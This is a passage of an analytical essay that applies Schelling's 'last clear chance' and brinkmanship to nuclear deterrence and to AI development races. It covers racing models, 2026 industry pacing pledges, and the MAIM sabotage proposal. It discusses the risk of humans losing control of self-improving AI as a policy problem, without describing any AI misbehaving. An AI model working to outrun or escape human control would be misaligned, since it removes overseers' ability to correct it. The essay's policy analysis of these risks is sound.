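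Some evidence supports the other side. In *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American military capability was on an ally's territory. When more of it was nearby but not on that territory, deterrence failed more often. They argue that forces nearby can intervene but leave an adversary unsure whether they will. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force can commit the country that sent it, because nationalism makes the force hard to abandon.

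Gartzke and Kagotani's result fits Schelling's view that soldiers on the spot are more convincing than a promise. But it does not separate small garrisons from large ones, which also deter by being able to fight. The case that a trip wire deters by itself remains weak, and a government that relies on one should not assume that a few deaths would make it fight, or that an attacker would expect them to.

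### Who makes the last decision

An accident does not start a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's account of brinkmanship neglects this decision. They replace his image of a curved slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and must choose whether to climb back up or go further down. The danger is that a leader in this position will choose badly because she is angry, frightened or mistaken about what the other side is doing. A subordinate may also make the choice for her.

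The historian Marc Trachtenberg made a related argument about 1914, the standard example of leaders losing control of events. As Hymans and colleagues recall, he concluded that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, still had a choice and decided to let events take their course. Other scholars dispute this. If Trachtenberg is right, then in some cases where nobody seems to have had the last chance, somebody had it and chose not to use it.

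Anger also weakens the premise that both sides want to avoid a collision. A leader bent on revenge may no longer prefer losing 1 to losing 10, and leaving him the last clear chance would then be a terrible mistake. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to believe their adversaries are more united and disciplined than they are. As the political scientist Joshua Rovner points out in the roundtable, this makes it hard for a competent government to convince anyone that it might have an accident.

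Schelling's best defense is that he had already included panic, madness, false alarms and misread intentions among the sources of risk. A leader's temper can create the risk as easily as a faulty radar. Pauly and McDermott accept much of this, since they think nuclear threats are credible precisely because human emotions are unpredictable. Their criticism is more damaging to brinkmanship as a policy than to Schelling's theory. The chess player can work out that one roll is worth the risk and two are not because the chance of disaster is known to be one in six, but no leader knows the chance that he or a rival will panic. McDermott (2026) adds that artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles increase the risk of misperception and leave leaders less time to decide.

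Rovner doubts that brinkmanship is either very useful or very dangerous. He finds few cases in which it brought concessions, and notes that leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons became cautious about nuclear ones. A leader who seems mad also gives his opponent no reason to expect that giving in will bring safety. Rovner's doubt that brinkmanship wins concessions is well founded, but the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence that the tactic is safe, since a small risk of war can persist for decades without one occurring.

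### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The political scientist Frank Zagare objects to the theory's logic. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, he argues that accounts of nuclear deterrence based on Chicken have to assume that states are rational when a threat deters them but irrational when they make one, since carrying it out would mean mutual destruction. Peace is not an equilibrium of the game either, because if one side is going to yield, the other does better by not yielding.

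Zagare counts only the equilibria without random choice. In the mixed equilibrium of the game used here, both drivers yield 81 percent of the time. But he is right that a threat is suspect if the person making it would not want to carry it out. His theory therefore requires players to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach.

In one of his games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender can concede or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger can back down or fight. The table shows how each player ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the challenger's ranking first.

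| Outcome | Challenger would back down | Challenger would fight |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Defender concedes | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Challenger backs down | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Conflict | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

Solving the game starts with the last decision. In the middle column, the challenger would rather back down than fight. The defender knows this and would resist, so the challenger makes no demand. In the right-hand column, the challenger would rather fight, so it makes the demand and the defender concedes. The defender prefers conceding to conflict in both versions, and the result depends entirely on what the challenger would do at the end.

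This is closer to Schelling's view than it first appears. A challenger that would back down at its last chance gains nothing by making a demand. If it can visibly remove that chance beforehand, the defender must concede to avoid a war. Because the challenger then has no choice left, it never has to make an irrational one.

Brinkmanship meets the objection differently because, as Pauly and McDermott note in the roundtable, a leader might have to be irrational to start a nuclear war but not to risk one. The chess player who stayed for one roll had an expected loss of 0.83 instead of 1, although he would never have chosen disaster outright.

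Neither answer helps a government that has staked only its reputation, still fully controls its forces, and would lose more by fighting than by backing down.

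## Racing among AI developers and states

Companies and governments competing to build more capable AI may all fear losing control of it, yet continue because each expects the others to. They can race, developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, limiting capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. To apply Schelling's four premises, we can ask who could still stop, who could not, and whether each side knows this. Writers on AI races do not seem to use the phrase "last clear chance", so the comparison is based on the structure of their models.

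### Leading and being level

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one and change speed at any time. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits may strike at any moment. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

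A firm with a clear lead can stop this risk from growing by pausing. Suppose *g* is 0.5, and the leader is two months of full-speed work above the threshold and six months ahead of its rival. If the leader pauses, the threshold rises to the leader's level in four months, before the rival gets there. Some danger remains during the pause because the leader's capability is still above the threshold. The rival cannot stop the risk from growing by pausing, because the leader sets the frontier whether or not the rival slows down.

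The leader's opportunity depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is only three months ahead, a racing rival catches up while the frontier is still half a month above the threshold. From then on, both firms have to hold back.

Either driver in a game of Chicken can prevent the crash by yielding, but when two AI firms are level in a race and one slows down, the other moves ahead and sets the frontier. A firm that made itself unable to stop would therefore not leave its rival the last clear chance, because the rival could not prevent the disaster by giving way.

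### Why both firms may keep racing

Each year of racing raises a firm's own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Compared with racing together, pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Fudenberg and Koh compare this cost with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. The actual hazard may rise over time. Level firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

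Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, so α − β is 0.04. The cutoff is then 0.02, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of disaster per year. If firms discount future profits at 8 per cent a year and the hazard is a constant 0.03, pacing is worth 16.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing 14.3 times. If the hazard is 0.01, racing is worth 20 times current annual profit and pacing still 16.7 times.

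Racing can remain an equilibrium above this cutoff, up to a hazard of (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.05 here. When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but is harmed less by its rival's growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up the same growth without this benefit. At a hazard of 0.03, slowing down is worthwhile only if both firms do it. The loss from slowing down alone may be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing throughout.

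Above the higher cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose to 0.75, the higher cutoff would fall to 0.025, and a hazard of 0.03 would be enough to rule out that equilibrium.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance would not change its choice. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes payoffs under which each side prefers restraint if the other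 holds back and racing if the other races. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, the firms face much the same choice but lack assurance that the other will hold back.

The best reply to a driver who cannot stop is to yield, but here the best reply to an AI firm that cannot stop is to race. A firm therefore has more to gain by proving that it can stop than by giving up that ability, which is the reverse of Schelling's advice.

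### What rivals cannot see

Firms can use the threat of a future race to keep each other from racing now. Each holds back as long as the other does, and races if it discovers that the other has not. This works only if they find out in time, which can be hard because AI companies often have more capable models in-house than those they have released.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a three-month lead, which its rival can no longer erase by racing too. Secrecy matters most when the firms have only a weak reason to cooperate. In the numerical example, pacing survives delays of up to about six years with a hazard of 0.03, but only up to about seven months with a hazard of 0.021, just above the lower cutoff.

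One remedy is to let outsiders see models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from the non-profit METR, who would work inside a company and track its progress. A firm might gain from admitting them even if it didn't value safety for its own sake, because its rival would have less reason to race.

The firms in this model also know exactly where the safety threshold is and can stay on it without risk. Real developers don't know where it is, so they are closer to Schelling's players with the die, who learn where the last chance was only after it has passed. However, the model counts only the firms' own lost profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to others, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

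### When a worse disaster deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, presents a rival model with a much bleaker result. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do. The first to deploy it wins the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

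Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The loser gets none of the prize. The table shows one player's average payoff for each outcome.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Deploys first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 0 |

Deploying first beats coming second by 40 in both rows. The expected loss from disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so a player prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 20, however bad the disaster would be. Yet deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 220 in the first row, or 2,020 in the second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

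The cancellation depends on leaving out the last column. Tan compares deploying with being beaten to it, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead regardless. But suppose a player who waits expects the rival to deploy with probability *w*. With a disaster cost of 200, waiting is worth −100*w*, which is better than the −60 from deploying if *w* is below 60 per cent. With a cost of 2,000, waiting is better if *w* is below 96 per cent. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

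In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down, watch how its rival responds and speed up again, and a leader's pause reduces the danger. In Tan's model, one irreversible decision determines the outcome, and waiting only affects who causes the disaster. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning profits. If the players in Tan's model agreed to share the prize equally, they would no longer have an incentive to deploy first.

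Tan's assumptions fit a final sprint better than the years before it. They also show how concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. By its own estimate, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and by 200 if it would mean a loss of 2,000. If each player considers itself the safer one, both may race harder the more they fear a disaster.

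### The promises of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage against a rival that kept racing, but it had also somewhat reassured rivals. The company later held that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

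In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* notes that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts welcomed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

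In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. As part of his plan to address this, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Two further steps depended on others: an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the speed of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that development should slow down.

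Their agreement did not by itself require them to give anything up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. That gives Anthropic a motive to lock in its lead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is also the only firm whose unilateral restraint can reduce the risk.

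The American government responded with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its terms. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that it left open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Such an accord may make racing safer, but it includes no provision for slowing down.

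Anthropic slowed down somewhat in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to help build its successors for the first 14 days, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

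| Statement | Who has to act | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Its reputation, and evaluators who can report a breach |
| The 14-day wait | Anthropic | Its reputation |
| The White House accord | Six companies | A moral obligation, with no legal force |
| Shared limits on the speed of progress | Rival companies and the government | Nothing until they agree |
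| Coordination with China | Both governments | Nothing until they agree |
| Altman's remark that pacing may be necessary | Nobody | Nothing, since it only expresses an opinion |

None of these statements removes anyone's power to race. Anthropic's are the strongest because they do not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic can withdraw them too. It described the 14-day wait as an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, but Anthropic would judge that itself. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

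The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the November promise is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. He argues that the driver has to stop, because slowing down is not enough. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total.

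The comparison is fair if nothing can clear the fog. Amodei argues for pacing because he thinks researchers can clear it by learning from present models how to make later ones safe. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. 84 days is short by that standard too. The delay in training is better evidence that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, though so far only for weeks.

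Amodei also wants the law to hold AI companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's proposal that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. This is the principle of comparative negligence, and it suits a race between evenly matched firms better than last clear chance, since neither firm alone had the final opportunity to prevent the disaster.

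### States and the threat of sabotage

In Tan's model, a state that falls behind can only wait for the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that it should instead threaten to sabotage the leader's project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even the approach of such a system threatens the power of everyone not building it. Rival states would therefore have good reason to disable or destroy the data centres involved.

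If the threat is credible, a state that starts racing has to choose between stopping and suffering sabotage. The damage from sabotage falls on the racing state alone, so it does not cancel out as the shared disaster does in Tan's model. The racing state then has the last chance to avoid an attack. But unlike Schelling's driver, who gives up the power to stop, the threatening state can still decide not to attack, and the racing state will hold back only if it expects an attack.

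Suppose state A gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 5 if state B stops it by sabotage. If *x* is the probability that B stops it, racing is worth 10(1 − *x*) − 5*x*, or 10 − 15*x*. A is deterred only if *x* is greater than two-thirds. To stop A, B has to notice the project in time and then disable it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, *x* is only 64 per cent, so A races.

Visibility is therefore a serious problem for the proposal. Large data centres are hard to hide, but A can easily hide a better training method inside an existing one, so B may see the computers without knowing how close A is to success. Supporters can answer that B doesn't need certainty, and that spies and defectors would give it some warning. But if B attacks on weak evidence, it may sabotage A even when A has held back, which gives A less reason to hold back.

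The **feasibility** of an attack is just as uncertain. A could spread its work over many protected sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere, so that an attack would only delay A. A delay may be enough if B can easily attack again, and it would give time for negotiation. But A would learn from each attack which weaknesses to repair.

B's opportunity may also close before A's. A can abandon its project at any point before it succeeds, but B can no longer stop the project once the new system can defend itself. B then has to decide early, while the evidence is still poor. If a race is already under way, B must also make A stop something it is doing, which Schelling thought was harder than deterring a first step.

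The risk of escalation weakens the case for sabotage. Suppose B loses 10 if A wins, and sabotage would prevent A from winning 80 per cent of the time. Sabotage then spares B a loss of 8 on average. If B would lose 100 in a war, it should not sabotage A when the chance of causing one is above 8 per cent. Supporters can reply that B could begin with quiet, limited sabotage. That would reduce the risk of war, but A might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault and miss the warning.

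Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing also give rivals a reason to go to war. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a rival has strong reason to fight before it loses the race. They conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Their argument supports MAIM's claim that rivals would intervene, but it gives little reason to expect the standoff to be stable.

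In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a smaller step, the White House's work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid treating an accident as an attack, though it cannot show either one how far the other has got in developing AI.
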